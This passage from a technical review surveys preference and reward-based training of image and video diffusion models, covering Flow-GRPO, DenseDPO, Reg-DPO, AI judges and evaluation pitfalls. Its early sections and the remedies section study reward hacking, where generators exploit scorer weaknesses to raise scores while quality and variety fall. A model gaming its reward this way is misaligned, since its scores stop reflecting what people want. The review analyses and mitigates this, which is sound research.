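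The model trained on PickScore has acceptable scores in the table even without the penalty, but its images had converged on a single style. Different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures, which can't be detected by scoring each image separately. PickScore also rewards many of the same qualities as the other measures.

The penalty doesn't fully prevent the loss of variety. Zhang and Liu measured the average distance between eight images for the same prompt, using features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network. In the model trained on the object rule with the penalty, the distance fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. The drop was largest for spatial relations, where the model learned one stock layout. Some of this loss is harmless, because failed images differ from one another in more ways than correct ones do. Still, the drop is larger than Liu and colleagues suggested when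 they reported very little loss of diversity.

Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared reward-based methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO raised the average of the HPSv3 and UnifiedReward scores, but the images became more uniform in style, according to the OneIG-Bench benchmark's stylisation score. The researchers attribute this to reward models that learned from generated images and inherited those images' biases.

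Different scores lead to different faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates an image piece by piece instead of by removing noise, with several rewards:

- With HPS, the images became colourful and oversaturated, and the model got worse at including the right objects. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.
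- With an object detector, or with a vision-language model that checked prompt match, the scenes became simpler and centred on the requested objects. Beauty and technical quality fell.
- With every reward, including a combination of HPS and the detector, the model produced structural errors such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

The last fault makes sense given how the scorers performed on 202 image pairs where only one image had visible artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and the aesthetic score did so only 42% of the time. ImageReward was the best existing scorer, at 68% with ties counted as half.

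### Ways to limit it

The penalty is the best-supported remedy for falling image quality. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, it preserved most of the quality while barely lowering the final task score. However, it slowed training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

Early stopping is simpler than the penalty but doesn't have the same effect. Liu and colleagues compared learning curves and found that a model trained for longer with the penalty could reach the high reward of the unpenalised model without losing image quality. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also objects that stopping before the collapse leaves its causes in place. Developers should still stop training when a measure outside the reward starts to fall, and they should check variety as well as quality.

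Training on several rewards at once makes it harder for a model to improve one quality at the expense of another. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five scores: GenEval, text accuracy, PickScore, the CLIP score and HPS v2.1. They compared it with released Flow-GRPO models, each trained on a single score.

| Training score | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
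| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
| Object rule, Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 1.06 |
| Text rule, Flow-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, Flow-GRPO | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 1.29 |
| Five scores, DiffusionNFT | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 1.49 |

Training on PickScore alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.54. Training on a mixture of scores came close to the best result on both rule-based measures and gave the best result on the other three. The mixed model also used a different training method, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from mixing. ImageReward was the only measure left out of the mixture, and no people judged the images.

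Because reward models use different scales, Xu and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward within the group and then take a weighted average:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{R_{k,i} - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group. Xu and colleagues also vary the weights by subject, giving more weight to prompt match in images that contain text, and to facial detail in portraits.

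A mixture of scorers can also miss structural errors, so *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* adds ArtifactReward, which prompts a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Its developers used about 200 labelled images to refine the prompt automatically, without retraining the model. It ranked the clean image higher in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised Janus-Pro's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. For a developer with a small annotation budget, a few hundred labels for one known fault may be more useful than the same number of general preferences.

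The choice of which denoising steps to train on also affects reward hacking. When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 steps, reward hacking appeared within a few iterations. Training on a subset, mostly the high-noise steps that set the layout, slowed it down, possibly because fine detail is easier to exploit than layout.

Using guidance in both generation and training made the images collapse, while leaving it out of both made the model forget styles and well-known faces. Xu and colleagues therefore used guidance to generate the images but not in the training loss.

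Another option is to repair the model afterwards. Chen and colleagues trained a Flow-GRPO model further on their pairs of photographs and repainted copies. This improved its automatic scores, made lighting and colours more natural, and made the style less uniform.

### Computing costs

Training on fresh images requires generating new ones throughout the run, whereas offline training uses a fixed set that is generated once. The standard Flow-GRPO setup generates 1,152 images per round, with 24 images for each of 48 prompts. If DiffusionNFT used a full round for each of its 1,700 iterations on five rewards, it generated about 2 million images. Syn-Pic has 232,000 images, which a developer can reuse for other models.

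Liu and colleagues used 24 A800 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours per day of training. RankDPO took 128 GPU hours to train SDXL on Syn-Pic, and training on FiFA's selected pairs took 18. The models and hardware differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

The scorer can also need a lot of compute. A DiffusionNFT run with the 8-billion-parameter judge from *RationalRewards* used 16 A100 GPUs, half of them only for scoring images. Xu and colleagues saved time by scoring each batch in the background while the generator made more images.

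The extra computation does lead to a higher reward. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted fine-tuning and DPO, using the same number of images per prompt. They trained each alternative on images from the original model and, separately, on images from a copy they updated every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO got the highest reward on both PickScore and GenEval, followed by DPO with images from the updated copy. Reward-weighted fine-tuning did not improve over time. But they measured the same scores that the methods optimised, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer the images.

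Small budgets bring much smaller gains. Zhang and Liu trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one GPU with the object rule. After 14,000 images, its success rate on new prompts had risen from 51% to 56%. Giving the original model a second attempt at each prompt would have raised the rate at least as much. Spatial relations needed more training. In a run that used only relation prompts, success on objects that appeared in training rose from 17% to 24% after 26,000 images and to 53% after 78,000. Success on pairs of objects that did not appear in training reached 40%. A developer with one GPU and a reliable checker may do better to generate several images and keep the best.

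## Doing the same for video

Generating several outputs and keeping the best one is far less practical for video, because a single clip can take minutes to make. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* that CogVideoX, an open video generator, takes 550 seconds to make one 720p clip on an H100 GPU. At $2 per GPU hour, that is about 31 cents per clip, compared with 0.08 cents per image in Syn-Pic. Generating 10,000 pairs would take more than 3,000 GPU hours and cost about $6,100, not including annotation.

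### What a labelled pair of clips costs

People also take longer to judge a clip than an image. In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) had at least three professional annotators score generated 5-second clips from 1 to 5 for image quality, motion, consistency with a reference picture, instruction following and overall quality. Each clip took an annotator about 20 seconds. The work took about ten days and produced 9,788 pairs, but the winner averaged at least 4 and beat the loser by at least 2 points in only 1,068 of them.

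If three annotators scored both clips in every pair, each of those 1,068 good pairs took about 18 minutes of work, or $3 at $10 an hour. Both figures would be about a quarter as large if the annotators scored each clip once and reused the scores.

Ties also waste annotation effort. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) assigned two annotators and a reviewer to each of 30,000 pairs, and about two thirds of the pairs ended in a tie.

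| Study | Pairs generated | Pairs left | Condition for keeping a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 9,788 | 1,068 | A good winner and a clear gap |
| Wu and colleagues | 30,000 | About 10,000 | Not a tie |
| Zhu and colleagues | 30,000 | 19,000 | One clean clip and one distorted clip |

Training also takes more memory. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the generator in memory, and large video generators have more than 10 billion parameters. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an open video generator, Du and colleagues estimate that the models and the optimiser's data alone take up about 130 GB, which exceeds the 80 GB on a single H100 GPU.

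### Why annotators can end up rewarding stillness

Current generators make clean clips more reliably when movement is slow, since fast movement often brings distorted limbs or flicker. Annotators often prefer a nearly still clip to a lively but flawed one, and a model trained on these choices learns to generate less movement.

Wu and colleagues measured this with dynamic degree, a score from the automatic video test suite VBench that reflects how much movement the clips contain. After ordinary DPO on human labels, their model's dynamic degree fell from 83.7 to 72.6 on prompts describing human action.

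This bias can be avoided. When Du and colleagues trained on their human-labelled pairs, the dynamic degree rose slightly, from 52.1 to 54.6. Their annotators scored motion separately, which may have made them less likely to favour still clips. To counter the bias in a model that ranks clips, Zhu and colleagues slowed about 10,000 clips by dropping and interpolating frames, then used the slow versions as the worse examples. The individual frames looked equally good, so the model had to learn to judge the motion.

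A single label for a whole clip also hides changes in quality within it. One clip in a pair may start well and end with a melting hand, while the other starts badly and ends well. In more than 60% of the pairs that Wu and colleagues labelled second by second, each clip was better than the other at some point. In such pairs, a whole-clip label trains the generator towards both the good and bad seconds of the winning clip.

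### How DenseDPO builds and labels its pairs

DenseDPO tackles both problems by giving the two clips the same motion and labelling them in short segments:

1. Take a real clip $x$ and its caption. Wu and colleagues collected about 55,000 clips with plenty of movement.
2. Choose a noise level $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, and mix the clip with two different draws of noise, giving $(1-\eta)x + \eta\epsilon^0$ and $(1-\eta)x + \eta\epsilon^1$.
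3. Have the generator denoise both mixtures using the caption. The noisiest steps, which settle the overall motion, have been skipped, so both results keep the real clip's layout and movement. They differ in details such as hands and faces.
4. Split both results into one-second segments. For each second, annotators pick the better segment or declare a tie.
5. Train on all the segment labels with a modified DPO loss.

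Starting from a partly noised clip also saves time, since a 40-step sampler needs only 26 to 32 of its steps.

Both clips must have the same noise level. When Wu and colleagues used different levels, the less noisy clip usually won the comparison, and the training loss fell quickly but the videos did not improve. They suspect that the model learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level, much as an image generator can learn to detect traces of artificial damage.

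The loss relies on the fact that a clip's squared denoising error is a sum over its frames, so the implicit reward also splits by segment. Write $r_f^0$ and $r_f^1$ for the two clips' implicit rewards in segment $f$. The label $l_f$ is 1 if the first clip is better there, −1 if the second is better, and 0 for a tie. Apart from a scaling factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\sum_f l_f\,(r_f^0 - r_f^1)\right)\right]$$

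Suppose the first clip is better in the first three seconds, ties in the fourth and is worse in the fifth. Its reward exceeds the second clip's by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 in those seconds.

- **One label for the whole clip:** The first clip wins, the total gap is 2.0 and the loss is 0.13. The model appears to have learned this pair.
- **One label per second:** The total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the loss is 0.44. Training continues, mainly because the model favours the wrong clip in the last second.

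### What DenseDPO gained

The table gives results on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion. The scores come from VisionReward, a reward model trained on human preferences between videos.

| Training | Labelled pairs | Text match | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Fine-tuning on the real clips | – | 0.773 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.675 |
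| Ordinary DPO, independent clips | 30,000 human | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| Same-motion clips, one label per pair | 30,000 human | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| DenseDPO | 10,000 human | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Same-motion clips, one label per pair | 55,000 by VisionReward | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| DenseDPO | 55,000 by GPT o3 | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |

With human labels, DenseDPO keeps the original model's motion and roughly matches ordinary DPO on everything else. People who compared the two models' videos for the same 128 prompts agreed, seeing clearly more motion in DenseDPO's videos and little other difference.

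DenseDPO used a third as many labelled pairs as ordinary DPO, but annotation took about as long because each 5-second pair needed five judgements. It did, however, require generating 40,000 fewer clips. It also wasted fewer pairs, since more than 80% had at least one segment with a clear winner.

With one label per pair, training on same-motion clips gave worse visual quality and text match than training on independent clips. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety between clips that share a layout. They also tested whether the gain from segment labels came from annotators being more careful with short segments, by combining each pair's segment labels into a single majority vote. The result was no better than with ordinary whole-clip labels, so the gain comes from training on separate segments.

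Wu and colleagues also found that randomly reversing 20% of the labels lowered visual quality from 0.376 to 0.368, and reversing 40% lowered it to 0.250. Using only half the labels lowered it to 0.305. They suggest that the quality of labels may matter more than their quantity. But all three results are also consistent with an effect of the amount of net signal, because reversed labels cancel out correct ones. Reversing 20% of the labels leaves about 60% of the original signal, halving the data leaves 50%, and reversing 40% leaves about 20%.

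### How well machines judge video

Wu and colleagues also tested automatic labelling. They gave GPT o3, an OpenAI model that can reason about images, eight frames per second from each clip and asked which clip had fewer artifacts. They asked twice, reversing the order of the clips, and recorded a tie if the answers disagreed. This check raised accuracy on short segments by about 10%.

They compared GPT o3 with four vision-language models that other researchers had fine-tuned on human judgements of video. The percentages show how often each model agreed with human annotators, excluding pairs that people had called ties.

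| Judge | One-second segments | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61.2% | 51.2% |
| LiFT | 65.0% | 55.5% |
| VideoReward | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT o3, whole clip at once | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT o3, majority vote over segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |

When GPT o3 compared whole clips, its accuracy was barely above chance. Comparing them second by second raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, with no extra training. The method depends on the clips having the same motion, since otherwise the same second of each clip could show quite different things.

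The shared motion also makes this a hard test for the reward models. They might agree with people more often on independent clips, which usually differ in more obvious ways. Even so, 60% accuracy on 5-second clips is low for a model meant to replace annotators.

DenseDPO trained on GPT o3's labels performed almost as well as the version trained on human labels, but used 5.5 times as many pairs. It also beat training on VisionReward's labels on every measure, even though VisionReward did the scoring. That comparison favours DenseDPO because VisionReward gave only one label per pair.

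Reward models can also encourage stillness. VideoReward has a single dimension for motion quality, so it doesn't distinguish smooth movement from a lack of movement. VisionReward assesses 64 aspects of a clip, grouped into nine dimensions, including one for the amount of motion.

### Real clips as the better example

A developer can avoid judging generated clips by assuming that a real clip is better. Du and colleagues took the first frame from each of 996 real clips of human activity, then used five video generators to animate the frames from descriptions of the clips. Pairing each real clip with its generated versions gave 4,932 pairs without any preference labeling. They converted all the clips to the same frame rate, length and range of picture sizes, which removes some of the cues a model could use to tell real clips from generated ones without learning about quality.

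They trained one copy of Wan2.1 on these pairs and another on 4,932 of their human-labelled pairs. In 495 comparisons of video quality, evaluators preferred the model trained on real clips 217 times and the other 95 times, with 183 ties. Adding the human-labelled pairs to the pairs with real clips made the results worse.

This doesn't show that real clips beat good human labels. To reach 4,932 human-labelled pairs, Du and colleagues had to include many with small score differences. At most 1,068 pairs had both a good winner and a clear score difference, and they did not test those pairs separately.

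Training on real clips can also go wrong. When Du and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on 12,000 pairs covering a wider range of subjects, the model's denoising error rose on both the real and the generated clips, and its videos eventually developed a grid-like blur. Their method, Reg-DPO, adds the ordinary denoising loss on the real clip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, e_\theta^w$$

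They set $\lambda$ to $\beta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct preference. This equals the weight DPO already puts on the pair, so it doubles the pull towards the real clip without changing the push away from the generated one.

| Training | Dynamic degree, human activity | Dynamic degree, mixed subjects | Reg-DPO's human results for video quality: better / same / worse |
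|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 68.2 | 308 / 76 / 111 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9 | 59.4 | 258 / 95 / 142 |
| DPO | 56.8 | 68.2 | 262 / 104 / 129 |
| Reg-DPO | 54.3 | 67.2 | – |

The last column compares Reg-DPO with the method in each row, using the human-activity clips. Fine-tuning on real clips alone reduced motion in both datasets, while the two methods that also used generated clips largely preserved or increased it.

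In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) give another reason to use real clips. When they generated three clips of the same complicated action, all three had badly formed limbs, so none was good enough to be the preferred example.

RealDPO pairs each real clip with three generated ones. The developers generate these once and store them in compressed form, and during training they slowly update the reference model toward the model being trained. The real clips show everyday activities and come from Pexels, a stock-footage site. No one compared outputs, but a vision-language model filtered the real clips and people then inspected them for quality and correct actions.

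Ten people rated videos for 18 test cases. The results are consistent with average ratings out of 5, expressed as percentages. The paper calls them win rates, but win rates among five methods ranked against each other would average 50%, and these average 65%. If they are ratings, RealDPO scored 3.67 for overall quality, compared with 3.28 for the original CogVideoX-5B and 2.91 for fine-tuning on the same clips. For motion, RealDPO scored 3.55 and the original 3.28. A vision-language model, by contrast, rated RealDPO's motion slightly below that of two methods based on reward models. With only 18 test cases, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

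### Reversed, shuffled and blurred copies

Cheng, Dong and their colleagues avoid generating any clips for training. Their discriminator-free DPO damages the real clip instead, the same idea as using damaged images as negatives:

- **Damage to time:** They play the clip backwards, or shuffle a block of up to a fifth of its frames.
- **Damage to the picture:** They blur the frames, shift the colours or add noise.
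- **Both together:** They might reverse a clip and shift its colours.

These edits take very little compute compared with 550 seconds of generation. The loss combines DPO with an ordinary denoising term on the real clip, as in Reg-DPO.

Thirty people rated videos from the 2-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX on a scale of 1 to 5. The average motion rating rose from 2.32 to 3.93, compared with 2.92 after fine-tuning on real clips alone. The visual rating rose from 3.12 to 3.51, while the same fine-tuning lowered it to 2.98. In sample videos, damaging only the picture left impossible leg movements and damaging only the timing left blur, while damaging both reduced both faults.

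Cheng and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO on generated or human-labelled pairs, so the ratings don't show how much quality, if any, they lost by using edited videos as negatives. They acknowledge that their edits imitate generators' faults imperfectly. In the image experiments, faults that generators rarely produce made poor negatives, and few video generators shuffle frames. Reversal also fails on some subjects, such as waves or a swaying tree, which can look just as natural backwards.

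The paper argues theoretically that the method works even though real and generated clips differ. But the proof assumes each frame is generated from the previous ones, whereas CogVideoX denoises all the frames together, so it's unclear how far the guarantee applies to the trained model.

### Choosing pairs by score

*VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from Flow-GRPO's) uses automatic scores to label generated clips. The model makes four clips for each of 10,000 user-written prompts. Each clip gets a combined score, called OmniScore, for picture quality, stability between frames and match with the prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring clips become the pair.

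Liu and colleagues give more weight to pairs with unusual scores. They estimate how common each clip's score is, take the geometric mean of the two estimates, and raise its inverse to the power 0.72 to get the pair's weight. A pair ten times as rare therefore counts about five times as much. Pairs of middling clips are common and their scores are usually close, so this weighting shifts training towards pairs with clearer differences.

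| Model | VBench total, before | After | PickScore, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 80.44 | 81.93 | 20.65 | 20.65 |
| T2V-Turbo | 80.95 | 81.80 | 21.15 | 21.18 |
| CogVideo | 79.30 | 79.80 | 19.81 | 19.79 |

The gains on VBench are weak evidence, because its measures inspired OmniScore. PickScore barely changed.

OmniScore is also biased toward still clips. A frozen clip would score high on four of its five measures of how frames relate (subject consistency, background consistency, flicker and smoothness), and only the fifth rewards movement. Wu and colleagues point to VideoDPO's results on VideoCrafter2 as another case of videos losing motion after preference training.

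Online VPO samples new videos during preference training and periodically updates the reference model, according to Zhu and colleagues. The preference pairs therefore stay close to what the model currently produces, but any bias in the score affects every new batch. Wu and colleagues place VideoDPO and Online VPO among methods that merge several quality measures into one score, and warn that such measures work only for short videos.

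### The dispute over online training

Flow-GRPO and similar methods train directly on the reward model's scores. Zhu and colleagues object that this requires detailed, stable scores, which open video reward models do not yet provide. Their method, Diffusion-APO, also generates new clips during training, but it uses a ranking model only to decide which of two clips is better. It then trains the generator on these preferences with a DPO loss.

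The low accuracy of reward models on 5-second clips supports their objection, as does one result from the small RealDPO study. A model tuned with DPO on pairs labelled by VideoReward received a lower overall rating than the original model, 3.05 against 3.28. But a model tuned by weighting clips with LiFT's scores was rated slightly higher than the original, at 3.37.

Diffusion-APO depends heavily on a learned judge. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, one for videos of people and one for everything else, on about 72,000 human-labelled pairs plus the slowed-down clips. On internal tests, the first scored 91.8% and 94.2% on two sets, and the second scored 78.5%. The problem may therefore be a lack of good open judges rather than a limit on what a judge can learn. Using only the order of two clips avoids problems with the scale of a score, but it doesn't help if the judge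 misses a fault.

The main change to DPO itself concerns noise levels. Diffusion-DPO usually draws them from the whole range, although a sampler visits only some of them. Diffusion-APO trains near the levels the sampler visits, which it finds by shifting an evenly spaced level $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{u} = \frac{s\,u}{1 + (s-1)\,u}$$

Setting $s = 5$ moves the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.83, so more training happens at high noise, where the model determines layout and motion. Each update combines four noise levels from the noisiest fifth of the range with one from the rest.

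Zhu and colleagues compared Diffusion-APO with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, using the same 19,000 human-labelled pairs and about the same amount of compute. The share of distorted videos fell from 21% to 15% with Diffusion-DPO and to 8% with Diffusion-APO. Choosing noise levels better therefore reduced distortion further without more labels.

They then built a longer process on Wan2.2, a newer version of Wan:

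| Stage | Human labels used | Distorted videos afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 14.0% |
| New pairs, chosen by the ranking model | About 72,000 pairs to train the ranking models | 7.5% |
| Labelled clips paired with new ones | 30,000 clips | 7.5% |
| Stored pairs | 50,000 pairs | 5.0% |
| Compression for faster generation | – | 7.0% |
| Further training on stored pairs | Not reported | 4.5% |

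The second stage targeted instruction following. On 256 prompts, evaluators preferred the new model 86 times and the previous one 22 times, with 148 ties.

Online training reduced distortion the most, but it also came first, when there were the most faults to remove. The later human-labelled pairs fixed some faults that the ranking model had missed. The whole process took about 64,000 GPU hours and more than 100,000 human judgements, so it shows how to combine human and machine labels on a large budget, but not how to align a generator with few human labels.

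Zhu and colleagues compared Diffusion-APO only with DPO, although they acknowledge that GRPO-based methods show particular promise for video. Flow-GRPO beat DPO on images, but only on the scores that both methods optimised, so the result doesn't resolve the objection that such scores are unreliable.

A stronger practical argument for pairs is that they take less compute. A standard Flow-GRPO round of 1,152 outputs would take about 176 GPU hours at CogVideoX's speed, although using fewer denoising steps during training would cut this severalfold. Online DPO needs only two clips per prompt instead of 24. RealDPO adds that online methods have to decode each compressed clip into full frames before scoring it, which takes a lot of compute at high resolution.

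Developers of open video models have not settled on one approach. The developers of HunyuanVideo and Wan used RLHF or DPO. Cheng, Dong and their colleagues cite another open model, Step-Video-T2V, as an example of DPO for video.

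## Testing whether people prefer the result

The studies of SPIN-Diffusion, ArenaPO, DeDPO and DiffusionNFT report higher automatic scores but no comparison by human judges. Omitting human judges is still common. For example, *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (November 2026) evaluates images with PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2, all from 2023.

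### When the same scorer picks the data and the winner

A developer who collects no new pairs can still use one of these scorers, all trained on human comparisons, to choose the training images, select the checkpoint and decide which model is best. If the scorer overrates saturated colours, the developer trains on saturated images, picks the checkpoint that produces the most saturated output and measures a large improvement.

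A common safeguard is to leave the scorer that selected the training examples out of the evaluation. Diffusion-DRO's developers chose their 500 demonstrations with HPS v2 and excluded it from their win rates. They also repeated the experiment with PickScore as the selector, so their results roughly measure how much a scorer favours its own selection. The table shows gains over Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, calculated from the average scores in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*.

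| Scorer that chose the demonstrations | Gain in PickScore | Gain in HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 0.84 | 1.61 |
| PickScore | 1.08 | 1.50 |

The gain measured by each scorer is larger when that scorer was also used to select the data. The difference is 22% of the gain for PickScore and 7% for HPS v2. Some of PickScore's extra gain may be real, because selecting data with PickScore also led to slightly better results on ImageReward.

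Excluding the scorer used for selection from the evaluation therefore removed only a small part of the measured improvement. The rest could be a real gain in quality or an error that both scorers share. *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) notes that both scorers start from CLIP and were trained on large sets of human preferences.

Requiring several scorers to agree is a stricter test than using one. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tested three predictors that try to pick a good output before the model generates it. The chosen images scored higher than the standard ones on HPS v2 for 52% to 58% of prompts, but on all three of HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward for only 17% to 21%. On ImageReward alone, the standard images scored higher more than half the time.

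The joint figure is meaningful only in comparison. If the two sets of images were equally good and the scorers made independent choices, each set would win on all three scorers 12.5% of the time. If the scorers always agreed, each would win on all three 50% of the time. A developer should also report how often the baseline wins on all three.

### Scorers and AI judges on current generators

Older scorers agree with people less often on newer images, and ImageReward was close to chance in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

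In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by keeping the image fixed and changing the text. A scorer passes if it scores the true description higher than the false one. The table shows accuracy on tests of composition, position and counting, where chance is 50%, next to accuracy on ImageReward's human preferences.

| Scorer | Human preferences | Composition (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
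|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The three older scorers are much better at detecting when a description mentions an extra object, with accuracies of 82% to 96%. For example, they can often detect whether a cup is present, but not whether it is to the left of the plate.

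HPSv3 started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the last two rows show that preference training made the model better at predicting human choices and worse at checking what an image contains. Su and colleagues suggest that the two images in an ordinary preference pair differ in style as well as content, so a scorer can succeed by judging style.

The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B is not a good substitute for human judges either. It agreed with people on only 50.4% of the image pairs that Hu and colleagues tested. A developer can use such a model to check facts about an image, but needs another way to find out which image people prefer.

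Larger AI judges agree with people more often, but they can disagree with each other. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* tuned FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, with several rewards and compared each tuned version with the original on 1,000 prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the version trained on PickScore alone to the original 46.1% of the time, and the version trained on a scorer built from Arena votes 50.7% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 51.7% with PickScore and 41.7% with the Arena scorer, so the two judges disagreed about which reward was better.

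FLUX.2-dev did worse with both judges after it was tuned with DiffusionNFT's five-score recipe. Gemini chose the tuned model's output only 29.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose it 39.6% of the time. A recipe that raised every reported score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can therefore fail on a stronger generator.

Two of the study's tuned models were also rated on the public Arena leaderboard. The last column below gives the expected win rate over the original model, calculated from the difference in ratings.

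| Tuned model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Expected from human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60% |
| Ideogram-4 | 55.3% | 62.3% | 53% |

Both judges got the direction right, but each overestimated one result by six points or more. Random mistakes would cause underestimates instead. If people prefer a model 60% of the time and a judge randomly reverses 30% of their choices, the judge will pick that model only 54% of the time. The overestimates suggest that the judges are biased toward something about the tuned images, although the voters' prompts and the choice of checkpoint could also contribute.

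The developers used Gemini to pick the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts they used to report the win rate, which can inflate it. If the checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, picking the highest scorer would add nearly 2 percentage points to the win rate, or about 6 with 100 prompts. A developer should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report results on another.

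The benchmarks used to assess judges also have faults. *RubricRM* (2026) found mismatched images and incorrect preference labels in GenAI-Bench, a widely used set of about 1,700 comparisons. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, a test of judges for text answers about images, overlapped with a common training set. Judges trained on that set scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for other judges, but did no better than the others on the remaining pairs.

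### Choosing a fair opponent

A new method can win because it started from a better model or trained on better images. To test the method itself, the developer has to give the competing methods the same starting checkpoint, images of the same quality, a similar amount of training, and a similar search for good settings.

Diffusion-DRO's results show how much the opponent matters. Its developers compared it with the released Diffusion-DPO model and with a version that they had first fine-tuned on Diffusion-DRO's 500 demonstrations. These are Diffusion-DRO's win rates, in per cent, on HPS v2 prompts:

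| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released Diffusion-DPO | 79.8 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 39.1 |
| Diffusion-DPO after fine-tuning | 63.6 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Diffusion-DRO's lead on the first three scores shrank by more than half when its opponent was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The CLIP result reversed, because fine-tuning had made the opponent's outputs more attractive but worse at matching prompts. Reporting only one of these opponents would be misleading about how well the outputs match prompts.

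Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same images is the most important baseline. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic v2 and compared it with the released Diffusion-DPO model. The fine-tuned model scored higher on all five automatic metrics and all three prompt sets. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, its ImageReward was 0.50, compared with 0.08 for Diffusion-DPO.

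A new method can beat Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 even if it teaches the model nothing beyond what ordinary fine-tuning would. Diffusion-DPO usually beats fine-tuning on SDXL, which gains little from copying the dataset's weaker images.

### How many judgements a win rate needs

For $n$ independent judgements and an observed win rate $p$, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

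With 100 judgements, a win rate of 69% has a margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.31/100} \approx 0.09$, so the plausible range is 60% to 78%. A win rate of 57% has a margin of nearly 10 points, so the range is 47% to 67%, which includes a tie at 50%.

The next table applies the formula to published comparisons, excluding ties. Three people judged each FiFA prompt, but the table counts each prompt only once, to be conservative.

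| Comparison | Win rate | Sample | 95% range | Clear of a tie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-KTO against Diffusion-DPO | 69% | 100 judgements | 60–78% | Yes |
| Diffusion-KTO against fine-tuning | 72% | 100 judgements | 63–81% | Yes |
| Diffusion-DRO against fine-tuned Diffusion-DPO | 57% | 60 prompts | 44–69% | No |
| Diffusion-DRO against fine-tuned Diffusion-KTO | 67% | 60 prompts | 55–79% | Yes |
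| PNAPO, overall preference | 56% | 200 judgements | 49–63% | No |
| FiFA against the full dataset, SDXL | 60% | 367 prompts | 55–65% | Yes |
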